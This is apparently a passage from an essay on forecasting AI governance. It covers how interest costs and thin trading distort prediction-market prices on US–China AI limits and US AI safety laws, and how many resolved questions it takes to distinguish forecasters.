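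In a hypothetical two-year Polymarket contract on a US–China limit on frontier AI, traders who wanted the same 4.2% a year would price No at about 92 cents and Yes at about 8, even if they all thought a limit impossible. Metaculus users stake no money, so its 9% forecast does not include this effect, and a market price of 9% for the same event would imply a much lower probability. Exchanges can reduce the effect by paying interest. Kalshi pays interest on traders' collateral, and Polymarket has introduced a 4% reward for some long-dated positions.

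Waiting for a contract to resolve also deters buyers of No more than buyers of Yes when the event is unlikely. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) gives the example of a contract at 20 cents, where a two-cent pricing error offers a buyer of Yes a return of 11.1% but a buyer of No only 2.5%, because No costs four times as much. Traders are therefore more eager to correct prices that are too low than prices that are too high, and unlikely events with distant deadlines stay overpriced.

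None of this explains the 8% price in the AI safety channel market. Its deadline was 11 days after it opened, and at 4.2% annual interest, waiting that long costs about a tenth of a cent per dollar.

Thin trading is a more likely problem in such short markets. In Le's data, the median political contract on Polymarket had 443 trades, whereas the contract on the AI channel had 11 when its price was 47%. Le also found that political trades of more than 100 contracts on Kalshi were less accurate than single-contract trades, with factors of 1.74 and 1.19 respectively. The difference was not reliable on Polymarket.

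### How many questions would settle the matter?

Suppose one forecaster gives every question on AI agreements a 4% chance and another gives every question 10%. Each No is slightly better evidence for the 4% forecaster, who gave it a probability of 96% against the other's 90%. The ratio is 0.96/0.90, or 1.067. For the evidence to reach odds of 20 to 1, a common standard, the number of consecutive Nos would have to be

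ln 20 / ln 1.067, or about 47.

Each Yes favours the 10% forecaster by 0.10/0.04, or 2.5 to 1, which cancels about 14 Nos. Even if the true rate is 4%, there will usually be a Yes or two along the way. The average gain in evidence per question is then

0.96 × ln 1.067 − 0.04 × ln 2.5 = 0.025,

and it takes about 118 questions to reach 20 to 1. If the true rate is 10%, it takes about 89.

The nine Nos in the scorecard favour a forecaster who gave every question a 4% chance over one who gave 10%, by 1.8 to 1. Counting the AI channel as a Yes changes the odds to 1.4 to 1 in favour of the 10% forecaster. Eleven questions resolved between June 2022 and May 2026, and at that pace 118 questions would take about 40 years to resolve.

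The real number is higher because the questions are not independent. Two rows of the scorecard concern the absence of the same treaty, and two more concern the same summit. A breakdown in relations between Washington and Beijing would cause a dozen questions to resolve No at once, and the 4% forecaster would deserve credit for only one correct judgement.

Questions with less predictable answers show much faster which forecasters are more accurate. If one forecaster gives 30% and another 70%, it takes about nine questions on average to reach 20-to-1 odds on which one is better. Forecasts for two open questions on American AI rules are in that range. One, in Astral Codex Ten's 2026 contest, is whether the United States will adopt an AI safety law or executive order during the year. In May, a Manifold copy of the question was at about 31%, according to Mantic, a website that follows such markets.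 The other is Polymarket's contract on a safety law before 2027, which stood at 30 cents that month, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*.

The Manifold price jumped 12 points on news that the White House was considering mandatory checks on new AI models. One automated trader, which had bet on No 48 days earlier with an estimate of 12%, switched to Yes with an estimate of 45%. The executive order that followed on 2 June made cooperation voluntary, so it would not satisfy the part of the rules about mandatory evaluations. The 31% price will score 0.10 if the question resolves No and 0.48 if it resolves Yes.
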